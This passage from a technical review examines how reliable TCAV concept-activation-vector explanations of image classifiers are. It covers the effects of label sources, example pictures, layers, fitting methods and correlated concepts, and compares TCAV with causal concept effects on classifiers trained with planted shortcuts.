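Another way to avoid collecting labels is to have a vision-language model, which connects pictures with text, label the task pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the number of mistakes matters less than their pattern. If c̃ is the machine's label, c the true one and f the picture's activations, training on the machine's labels gives the right vectors when

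average of (c̃ − c) × f = 0

for every concept and every activation. Random mistakes satisfy this condition approximately, because they cancel out over many pictures. Suppose instead that the machine says "boat" whenever it sees water. Its mistakes then rise and fall with the activations for water, and the vector for "boat" will turn towards water.

They tested this on the same artificial images. They compared randomly flipped labels with labels from CLIP, from DINOv3 (another model that can match pictures with text) and from Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for objects matching a phrase.

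| Source of labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels did almost no harm. The fixed rule with Grounding DINO did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes, even though concept accuracy was 85 per cent. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, but because most concepts are absent from most pictures, answering "absent" is usually right.

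Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling programs by the average correlation between their mistakes and the activations. The values were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This ranking would make Grounding DINO the best choice, yet it did worst by far under the fixed rule. The correlation can show that mistakes are systematic, but differences this small are a poor basis for choosing between programs.

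The artificial images also don't show how well these programs label photographs. When Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with the standard CUB labels, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (nearly all the attributes it reported were correct) and a recall of 0.90 (it found most of those present). CLIP's precision was only 0.53 and its recall 0.58. On photographs of celebrities, Grounding DINO's precision fell to 0.56 and its recall to 0.54. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that all three of their programs made systematic mistakes on CUB, but a statistically significant correlation may have little practical effect.

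Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but to need more computing. But *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that concepts learned from machine labels can be substantially worse than those learned from human ones. It is safest to have people label a small sample of the task pictures and compare the machine's labels with theirs for each concept.

### How far this applies to TCAV

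Aysel and colleagues' percentages do not apply to TCAV. They depend on the weights of a replacement classifier, which TCAV doesn't have, and come from testing lists of reasons for single pictures, which TCAV doesn't produce. The random-vector result applies only in part. TCAV keeps the original network, so no new classifier can learn to compensate for bad vectors, and nobody would cite the network's accuracy as evidence for the vectors.

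The mismatch between concept pictures and task pictures fully affects TCAV. An analyst who fits "striped" to close-ups of textures and then scores photographs of zebras is doing much the same as Schmalwasser and colleagues, who used abstract patterns and got vectors about 62 degrees from the true directions. But a misplaced cut-off does not harm TCAV, which uses only a vector's direction. The vectors from pictures in which every object had the concept would therefore probably have worked well for TCAV, despite their 70 per cent accuracy.

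TCAV is more vulnerable in another way. In the test with randomly flipped labels, the vectors identified concepts with 98 per cent accuracy, but their average cosine with the true directions was only 0.02. Very different directions can evidently identify the same concept. In the three-activation example, both (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, −2) give a score of exactly a₁ for every picture, because a₃ always equals a₁ + a₂. If the gradient of the class logit is (1, 0, 2), the concept sensitivity is 1 for the first vector and −1 for the second. The first would give a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0, although no test of whether the concept is present could distinguish them.

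The support vector machine that TCAV uses by default avoids this extreme case because it builds its vector entirely from the activations of the example pictures. It offers less protection along directions in which those pictures vary only slightly. Checking a TCAV vector against people's labels on the class's own pictures is worthwhile because it can reveal that the vector has the wrong name, but a vector that passes may still point in the wrong direction.

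## How much does the score depend on the examples, the layer and the fitting method?

A TCAV score can rise, fall or reverse when the analyst changes the example pictures, the layer or the method of fitting the vector, even though the classifier stays the same. Aslam and colleagues also ran their test of neckties and hair colour at a late layer of a DenseNet. The score averaged 1.000 with the mean-difference vector, which runs from the average activations of the comparison pictures to those of the concept pictures, but 0.452 with a vector fitted by a support vector machine. The lower average did not differ significantly from the neutral 0.5.

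### Example pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with each of two sets of labelled pictures. Both sets are parts of Broden. ADE20K has 19,733 pictures and Pascal has 10,103.

They first fitted a linear classifier that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels alone, and listed the concepts with the largest weights:

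| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20K | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

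They attribute the differences to the pictures in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal pictures but 0.5 per cent of ADE20K pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE20K's show the whole room.

They then fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts at the layer before the output. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92 per cent on ADE20K and 88 per cent on Pascal, where guessing would give 50. But the ADE20K and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, with 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for a concept were on average only slightly more alike than random ones.

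Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors rather than TCAV scores, and very different vectors can give the same score. But everything after this layer is linear, so each vector scores either 0 or 1, depending on whether its dot product with the class's weights is negative or positive. Two nearly perpendicular vectors could easily get different scores.

They recommend choosing example pictures (the probe dataset) that resemble the ones the classifier was trained on. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to copy the original network's answers. The copy matched 75.7 per cent of the answers on ADE20K and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation based on each dataset could capture. For TCAV, which keeps the original last layer, the figures are better read as a rough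 measure of the mismatch between the probe and training pictures. Even with a suitable dataset, small changes to the input images can alter the scores.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this makes little sense if toilets are harder for the network to recognise than bathrooms. They fitted linear classifiers for the concepts to the activations of a ResNet-18 and measured their normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it and corrects for how rare the concept is.

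The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for CUB attributes and 65.9 per cent for species. A method that splits a prediction into a sum of concept vectors gave the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. In every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. Bathrooms scored 43.3 per cent, while toilets scored 39.9, showers 18.8, countertops 12.6, bathtubs 11.1 and screen doors 9.6.

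The comparison favours the classes because the scene network learned from scene labels throughout its training, whereas the concept classifiers were trained only on activations from a network that had learned other labels, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Switching to activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but errors in the concept labels could also have lowered the results, especially for CUB.

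Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule is too strict, because a network can combine several weak clues into a confident answer. It might identify most bathrooms even if it recognises toilets, showers and bathtubs unreliably. But a vector that cannot pick out bathtubs should not be called "bathtub", whether the network, the labels or the number of examples is at fault.

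### Comparison pictures

The comparison pictures also affect what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures of each. The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the comparison pictures were random skin pictures, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

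However, in the second set of vectors, the one for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11. Its cosine with every other concept was zero or negative. Opposites should be among the least similar concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vectors resembled each other because they used the same comparison pictures.

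The vectors for stripes and dots in the earlier example were similar because both mostly represented texture. The two vessel vectors may likewise mostly represent "has visible vessels".

In the TCAV scores from these vectors, irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers with either set of comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues still reject the scores from both sets because they doubt that the vectors represent the named signs. So a score can be stable and medically sensible even when its vector doesn't represent the sign it is named after.

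### Different random pictures

Even when all the pictures come from the same source, each new draw of random comparison pictures gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, for a fixed set of concept pictures, the vector's variance, summed over all its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of each picture's concept sensitivity falls at the same rate. Their tests on a ResNet-50 with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures agree with this.

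The TCAV score behaves differently because it counts signs. Suppose a new draw of random pictures turns the vector in the five-zebra example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.917), a change of about 13 degrees:

| Zebra picture | Sensitivity with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with (0.4, 0.917) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| **Mean sensitivity** | 0.68 | 0.61 |
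| **TCAV score** | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Only picture 2 changes sign, but that accounts for the whole drop in the score.

Using more random pictures may not make the score more stable. Suppose that as N grows, the vector approaches (0.447, 0.894), for which picture 2 has a sensitivity of exactly 0. Each fitted vector falls slightly to one side or the other, so the score is 0.8 about half the time and 0.6 otherwise, however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau call such pictures borderline points. Few real pictures have a sensitivity of exactly 0, so a large enough sample should fix the sign of most sensitivities. But in most of their experiments, which used between 10 and 300 random pictures per fit, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the variance of the vectors kept falling.

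### One large sample or many small ones

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random pictures into several sets, fitting a vector to each and averaging the TCAV scores. With s independent sets, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/s. They recommend a single large sample only when the analyst needs a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a network.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the pictures to fit one vector and replacing the count of signs with a smooth function:

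α-TCAV score = average over the class's pictures of Φ(α × S(x))

Here S(x) is the concept sensitivity of picture x, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, so a picture with a sensitivity near 0 counts as about half a vote. Φ(2) is about 0.98, which is nearly a full vote. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near 0 gives every picture 0.5. With α = 5, the new vector in the zebra example raises the score only from 0.76 to 0.79, because picture 3 moves closer to neutral.

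To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues suggest dividing each picture's sensitivity by its standard error, τ(x), which measures how much the sensitivity would vary if the analyst collected new examples:

calibrated score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

If the errors follow a bell curve and the analyst has no prior expectation about the sensitivity, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive. A measured sensitivity S of 0.04 with a standard error τ of 0.1 gives Φ(0.4), or about 0.66.

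The two recommendations conflict because splitting the sample changes the expected score. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is two standard errors above 0 when all the examples are used to fit a single vector. That vector gives the right sign 98 per cent of the time. If the analyst splits the examples into 16 sets, each vector's standard error is four times as large, so the sensitivity is half a standard error above 0 and the sign is right 69 per cent of the time. Averaging over the 16 vectors makes the score more repeatable but moves the expected score from 0.98 towards 0.5. Two analysts who split the same examples into different numbers of sets could therefore get stable but different scores.

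Under Schnoor and colleagues' assumptions, a single vector can also reproduce the expected result of splitting if the analyst multiplies S/τ by 1/√(s − 1) before applying Φ. The variance is then about a third lower than with splitting, so their method makes better use of a fixed number of examples, provided that the analyst can estimate the standard errors well. Splitting is still reasonable for anyone who wants to keep the ordinary TCAV score.

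The calibrated score also has limits. It measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity, so a tiny sensitivity with an even smaller standard error still counts as almost a full vote. For a picture whose true sensitivity is 0, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst collects. Calibration reduces the variance of that vote from 1/4 to 1/12.

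### The layer

Different layers can give contradictory scores for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements, their collection of artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, yet "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, stripes counted in favour of tigers and leopards at a late layer but seemed to have no effect at earlier ones, although every layer they tested encoded stripes with more than 96 per cent accuracy.

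One reason is that vectors at two layers can't usually represent the same change. Suppose the step between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 does nothing. No single vector at the later layer can match both effects. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every picture requires the step between the layers to be linear, apart from a part that repeats at intervals of exactly the first vector. They consider such repetition unlikely. When they used an optimiser to search for a matching vector in a real network, some error always remained, though ordinary concept vectors matched better than random ones.

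To measure how often layers disagree, they count the layers where a concept scores above the average of random vectors:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

Consistency is 1 if all layers give the same direction, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for photographs, which covered 16 concepts and 6 classes. The layers split evenly in only 5.5 per cent of cases for Elements and 2.1 per cent for photographs. But consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23 per cent of cases for Elements and 14 per cent for photographs, so an analyst who tests only one layer risks reaching a conclusion that tests on other layers would contradict.

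Aslam and colleagues are more optimistic about layers near the output. They propose E-TCAV, which calculates the score at the penultimate layer and uses it for the last few layers as well. This saves time because everything after the penultimate layer is linear, so one multiplication replaces a separate gradient for every picture. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores. Across several datasets and networks, it was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one, but there were large exceptions. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results were:

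| Layers before the penultimate one | Agreement, mean-difference vector | Agreement, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Agreement is perfect in the first row because only an average over positions separates the two layers, so mean-difference vectors fitted to the same pictures must have the same sign of sensitivity at both. The value of 0.244 in the last row means that the two layers tended to give opposite results, since agreement would be 0.5 if the penultimate score were 0 or 1 and the other layer were neutral.

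E-TCAV is therefore a reasonable shortcut where someone has already checked that the layers agree. It can't serve as that check itself.

### Concepts that share a vector

A vector can represent several concepts at once, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" in three versions of Elements. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors showed no positive similarity. In the version from the earlier example, where only triangles could be red, their cosine was only slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two fits of the same concept.

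Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarity. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, so the vector for "red" also partly represented "not blue" and "not green". A high score for red could therefore mean that red makes the class more likely, that blue makes it less likely, or both.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors in a study and comparing the results with what people would expect. If the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" are very similar, for example, there is reason to doubt that they represent the concepts they are named after. Even an expected similarity, such as between "blue" and "sky", means the scores may not separate the two concepts.

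### Position in the picture

A convolutional layer has separate activations for each position in the picture, so a vector can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues test for this by mapping the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each position. The average map was even when the example pictures had stripes in random places, but when the stripes were always on one side, its values were high there and close to zero elsewhere.

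The position of a concept in the example images can affect its score. For a network with a class called "striped triangles on the left", vectors fitted to stripes or triangles on the left scored high, while those fitted to stripes or triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. This dependence on position was useful because it showed that the network treated the two sides differently. But an analyst who had unknowingly collected examples with stripes only on the right might have concluded that stripes did not matter.

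In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" (black rectangles at the edges of a photograph) was strong mainly along the top. The researchers randomly flipped the example pictures horizontally and vertically, then fitted the vector again. Its accuracy improved, but the map of where it was strong changed only a little. Flipping is an easy fix, but it would spoil a concept that depends on position.

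### Separating pictures and changing activations

The direction that best separates two groups of pictures can differ from the direction in which a concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes raise the first activation by 1 and don't change the second, while brightness raises both by b. A striped picture then has activations (1 + b, b) and a plain one has (b, b).

A linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones. Its vector is (0.71, −0.71), but adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0). If the class logit is a₁ + 2a₂, adding stripes raises it by 1, and the TCAV score for (1, 0) is 1. The sensitivity along the classifier's vector is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so its TCAV score is 0. This sensitivity is negative because moving along the classifier's vector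 also darkens the picture, which lowers the logit more than the added stripes raise it.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe these as the directions for reading and writing a concept. The reading direction detects whether the concept is there, and the writing direction shows how the network's prediction responds when the concept changes. They cite a formula from work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) on brain imaging, which converts one into the other:

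writing direction = covariance of the activations with the read-out / variance of the read-out

In the example, the read-out is a₁ − a₂. If brightness is unrelated to stripes, the formula gives (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the same idea to concept activation vectors. They prove that when each picture either has the concept or lacks it, the best estimate of the writing direction is the mean-difference vector. They also calculate how far a classifier's vector tilts in a two-dimensional case like this one. If the concept moves activations along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature moves them along (sin τ, cos τ) with a variance of 1, the direction with the least interference is

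(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

where σ² is the variance of any other noise in each activation. With τ = 45° and no other noise, this is (1, −1), the direction in the stripes example, which is 45 degrees from the truth. With σ² = 0.5, it is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the truth.

The units of the activations also matter. Multiplying one activation by ten makes the concept's effect on it ten times as large, but makes its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression a tenth as large. Its entry in the mean-difference vector grows with the effect, as it should.

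To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of pictures that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp added to a skin photograph. They used the change in activations within each pair as the concept's true direction. Mean-difference vectors were closer to this direction than those from a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. The support vector machine was better, though, at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

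They also tested TCAV on artificial birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. In two of three networks, only the mean-difference vectors gave scores that were all 0 or 1, the furthest possible from 0.5. In the third, a ResNet-18, every fitting method did so. The test is lenient because it treats a score of 0 as being as good as 1, so a method would pass even if its scores indicated that a defining wing made its class less likely.

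But the mean-difference vector works well only if the concept pictures and comparison pictures are similar on average in every respect other than the concept. Suppose the striped pictures in the earlier example are also 2 units brighter on average. The mean difference becomes (3, 2), which mixes stripes with brightness, while the classifier's vector stays the same. If the logit is a₁ − 2a₂, adding stripes still raises it by 1, but the sensitivity along the mean difference is negative, so this time only the classifier's vector gives the right score.

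The evidence on stability is also mixed. Aslam and colleagues found that scores from mean-difference vectors varied less between fits than those from a support vector machine in 10 of 12 combinations of image network and dataset. On ImageNet, however, the support vector machine usually gave better agreement between layers, and they recommend it there. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different fitting methods give very similar vectors, but the necktie scores show that this is not always true. Pahde and colleagues suggest choosing the method by its purpose. A classifier may be better for detecting a concept, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, while the mean difference is better for measuring sensitivity to it.

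### What a reported score should include

These results suggest publishing a set of checks with any TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues recommend the checks for layers, related concepts and position.

| What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Where the concept and comparison pictures came from, and the score with pictures from a second source | The score moves to the other side of 0.5 |
| How accurately the vector detects the concept in new pictures like those the classifier handles | Accuracy is close to guessing |
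| The number of fits, the number of pictures in each, and the spread of the scores | The average is near 0.5 or the spread is wide |
| The mean sensitivity as well as the TCAV score | The score changes between fits while the mean hardly moves |
| Scores at several layers, including any that disagree | Some layers score above random vectors and others below |
| Cosines with related and opposite concepts | Opposites point in similar directions |
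| A map of the vector's strength at each position | The vector is strong in one place for a concept that can appear anywhere |
| The fitting method, and the scores from both a classifier and the mean difference | The two methods give opposite answers |

If the checks disagree, the analyst should report the disagreement instead of choosing the most convincing result. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph seemed to count in favour of cancer at one layer and against it at a later one. The accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

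## Does a high score mean the classifier relies on the concept?

A TCAV score can be stable across example pictures, layers and fitting methods and still be 1 for a concept that the classifier ignores. To find out how often this happens, experimenters must already know what the classifier relies on. They usually arrange this by planting a shortcut, such as a caption or a hospital tag, in the training pictures. They control how well the shortcut predicts the class, and can measure how the classifier's output changes when they add or remove the shortcut.

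### Captions and pasted dogs

Kim and colleagues trained four networks to tell zebras, cabs and cucumbers apart. They captioned each training picture at the bottom with the name of its object, such as "cab", then replaced some of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit". Each network's training set had a different rate of wrong captions, such as zero or 30 per cent. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it had learned to recognise the objects rather than read the captions.

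For each class, they fitted one vector to the pictures and another to the captions, with all the other pixels randomly shuffled. The TCAV scores agreed with the networks' behaviour. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and "cab picture" scored high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the caption error rate, and so did the score for "cucumber picture".

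This small test involved four networks, and Kim and colleagues describe the match for only two of the three classes, without calculating how close it was. Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect measure of what a network uses. Suppose a network gives a class 1 point if the object matches it and 2 points if the caption does. Without captions, this network is always right. But if someone writes "zebra" under a cab, "zebra" wins by 2 points to 1. High accuracy without captions therefore shows that the object is enough for a correct answer, but the caption may still influence the network when it is present. The *Visual-TCAV* experiment described earlier was a stricter test because the researchers stamped the wrong letters instead of removing them.

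Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ran a larger test. They trained ten networks to recognise ten kinds of scene, after pasting a dog into every picture of some kinds. In the first network's training pictures, only bamboo forests had dogs, so the dog was enough to identify the scene. The tenth network was trained with dogs in every scene, which made them no help in telling scenes apart. To measure each network's reliance on the dog, they removed it from the bamboo forests and recorded the fall in accuracy. The TCAV score for "dog" tracked this fall more closely than any of the saliency maps they tried, although one of them, GradCAM, came close.

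The test was made easier by a clear split among the ten networks. In the six networks with dogs in one to six classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. In the other four, it changed accuracy by 2 points at most. A high correlation therefore mainly requires telling networks that use the dog from networks that don't. The example pictures were also better matched than photographs from an image search usually are. Yang and Kim compared 100 scenes with a pasted dog to 100 scenes with no pasted object, so the two sets differed in little except the dog.

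### How an unused concept gets a full score

For example, a zebra classifier might have two activations at the chosen layer, one (a₁) that tracks stripes and another (a₂) that tracks grass. If the zebra logit equals a₁, grass has no effect on it.

An analyst now collects pictures of grass, many of which also show zebras, and random comparison pictures, few of which do. On average, a₁ is 0.5 higher and a₂ is 1 higher for the grass pictures than for the comparison pictures. The mean-difference vector for "grass" is therefore (0.5, 1), or (0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1. The gradient of the logit is (1, 0) for every picture, so the sensitivity to "grass" is always 0.45 and the TCAV score is 1. The vector for stripes is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to stripes is always 1 and the TCAV score is also 1.

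The significance test wouldn't catch this mistake, because the grass pictures contain too many zebras in every fit. The mean sensitivity is a little more informative, because at 0.45 it is below 1, but it should be 0.

A vector from a linear classifier can avoid the problem if the examples include enough exceptions. Suppose each activation is either 0 or 1, and zebras appear in three-quarters of the grass pictures and a quarter of the others. The mean difference is still (0.5, 1). But a support vector machine finds the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, which is exactly along a₂ because each group includes pictures with and without zebras. The vector is therefore (0, 1), and the sensitivity is correctly 0. If all the grass pictures had zebras and none of the others did, the vector would be (0.71, 0.71), which gives stripes and grass equal weight.

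A real layer has thousands of activations and the analyst may have only a few dozen pictures, so this protection is often weak. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary concept vectors with vectors deliberately fitted to detect features that tend to accompany the concept, instead of the concept itself. It reports that vectors from linear classifiers often identify a concept accurately while depending heavily on such features.

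### Changing only the concept

The direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a concept is to change the concept in the picture and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that does this:

causal concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, E is the average over images, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The term "do" means setting the concept by altering the images rather than selecting images that already have it.

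When two concepts often appear together, a classifier's output for one can correlate with the other even if the classifier doesn't use it. Goyal and colleagues imagine a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles are strongly correlated, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without using the cars. Its average output for "bicycle" is higher for photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. But editing out the cars hardly changes the output, so the causal concept effect of cars is close to zero.

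This is reliance as defined at the start, averaged over many pictures. A concept that raises the output by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the output in every picture.

To compare the measure with TCAV, Goyal and colleagues drew red or green bars, which they could edit exactly, and trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one training set, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and gave the same answer when they recoloured a bar. Colour therefore had a causal effect of 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

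They repeated the comparison with other training sets and three other tasks. In the first, networks recognised digits whose colour was correlated with the number. The TCAV scores were again higher than the causal effects. When the correlation was strongest, the score was 0.16 and the causal effect was 0.09. In the second, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In the third, a network classified celebrities as women or men, and the concept was blonde hair. They couldn't edit hair colour exactly, so they estimated its effect with StarGAN, a program that generates realistic versions of a face with different hair. The table gives results for the bars and the last two tasks.

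| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
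| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60% of women, 40% of men | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. Some of the gap between the TCAV scores and the effects comes from their different scales. TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a score of 1.00 beside an effect of 0.58 isn't an error in itself. Within each task, the TCAV scores in the table put the networks in the right order, apart from one tie.

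But the order is weak evidence for TCAV. A stronger correlation in the training pictures makes a network rely more on the concept, and it can also tilt the concept vector towards the class. The scores would then rise with the effect even if TCAV detected only the tilt. The network trained on the 90 per cent set helps to distinguish the two explanations because it didn't use colour at all. Its TCAV score was still 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of a network that relied heavily on colour. If the examples of red came from the same biased pictures, nine out of ten were horizontal bars, and a vector for "red" would have pointed partly towards "horizontal".

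### The difficulty of making the pictures

Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but changing one concept in a photograph while keeping everything else the same is harder. To measure how much a classifier for "doctor" relies on the doctor being a man, we would ideally compare a picture of a male doctor with one of a woman in the same clothes, position and room. Goyal and colleagues tried to produce such pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a short code and rebuild them. Their network also takes the concept as an input, so a user can keep the code and switch the concept.

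A program that generates pictures can be used to estimate a concept's effect in two ways. The first method generates both pictures of a pair from a random code. The second starts from a real picture, works out its code and generates a version with the concept switched. For the most biased set of bars, where the true effect was 0.58, the first method gave 0.59 and the second gave 0.30. For the pasted object, where the true effect was 0.69, they gave 0.65 and 0.35. The first method's estimates were therefore close to the true effect, but the second's were only about half of it. The second method came much closer on blonde hair, giving 0.51 against a reference of 0.52, but that reference was itself an estimate from pictures generated by StarGAN.

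The generator learns from the classifier's training pictures, so it can pick up the same correlations. When used to add a bicycle, it may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks of the estimated effect. It should be large when the "concept" is the class itself, and close to zero when the "concept" is a label assigned at random. Their generator passed both checks on coloured digits. They point out that an estimate that fails a check is probably wrong, but one that passes isn't necessarily right. Some concepts also can't be changed one at a time, since adding "night" to a picture changes "daylight" too.

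### Marks planted in X-rays

Adding an artificial shortcut to the images avoids most of these difficulties. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three kinds of shortcut: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. One of their tasks was to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and the shortcut appeared only in X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

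To check that each network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures it had placed in other classes, added the mark and counted how many it then placed in the marked class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every mark and class. This ground truth is more reliable than accuracy without captions because it measures the effect of adding the mark.

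When Adebayo and colleagues included the shortcuts among the concepts to test, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, the scores from a network with a shortcut did not differ significantly from those of a normal network. An analyst who doesn't suspect the tag would therefore have no warning of it.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a method that may do better on this last point. It tests the method on classifiers trained with a coloured block in 0 to 100 per cent of the pictures of each class. The method's scores for the real concepts shrank as the classifiers relied more on the block. This shrinkage correlated with the classifiers' measured preference for the block at 0.85 on celebrity faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. A general fall in scores could therefore indicate a shortcut that nobody has listed, but an analyst with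 only one classifier has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV raises few false alarms, whereas saliency maps tend to highlight the tag even in normal networks. This result is more favourable to TCAV than Goyal and colleagues' result, possibly because of the choice of example pictures. If the examples of "tag" include X-rays of children at every stage, the vector should not point towards any particular stage, but if they all come from young children, it could point towards the early stages. A study of skin-cancer classifiers shows how much the choice of examples can matter.

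### Dividing up a layer's variance

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as TCAV go wrong because they examine one concept at a time. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), analyses all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the others and the class labels.

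The analyst needs labelled pictures that were not used to train the network, which Rane and colleagues call the auditing dataset. For each picture, the analyst records the activations, the labels for every available concept, and the true class. The program rescales all of these values to the same spread and then works in two stages.

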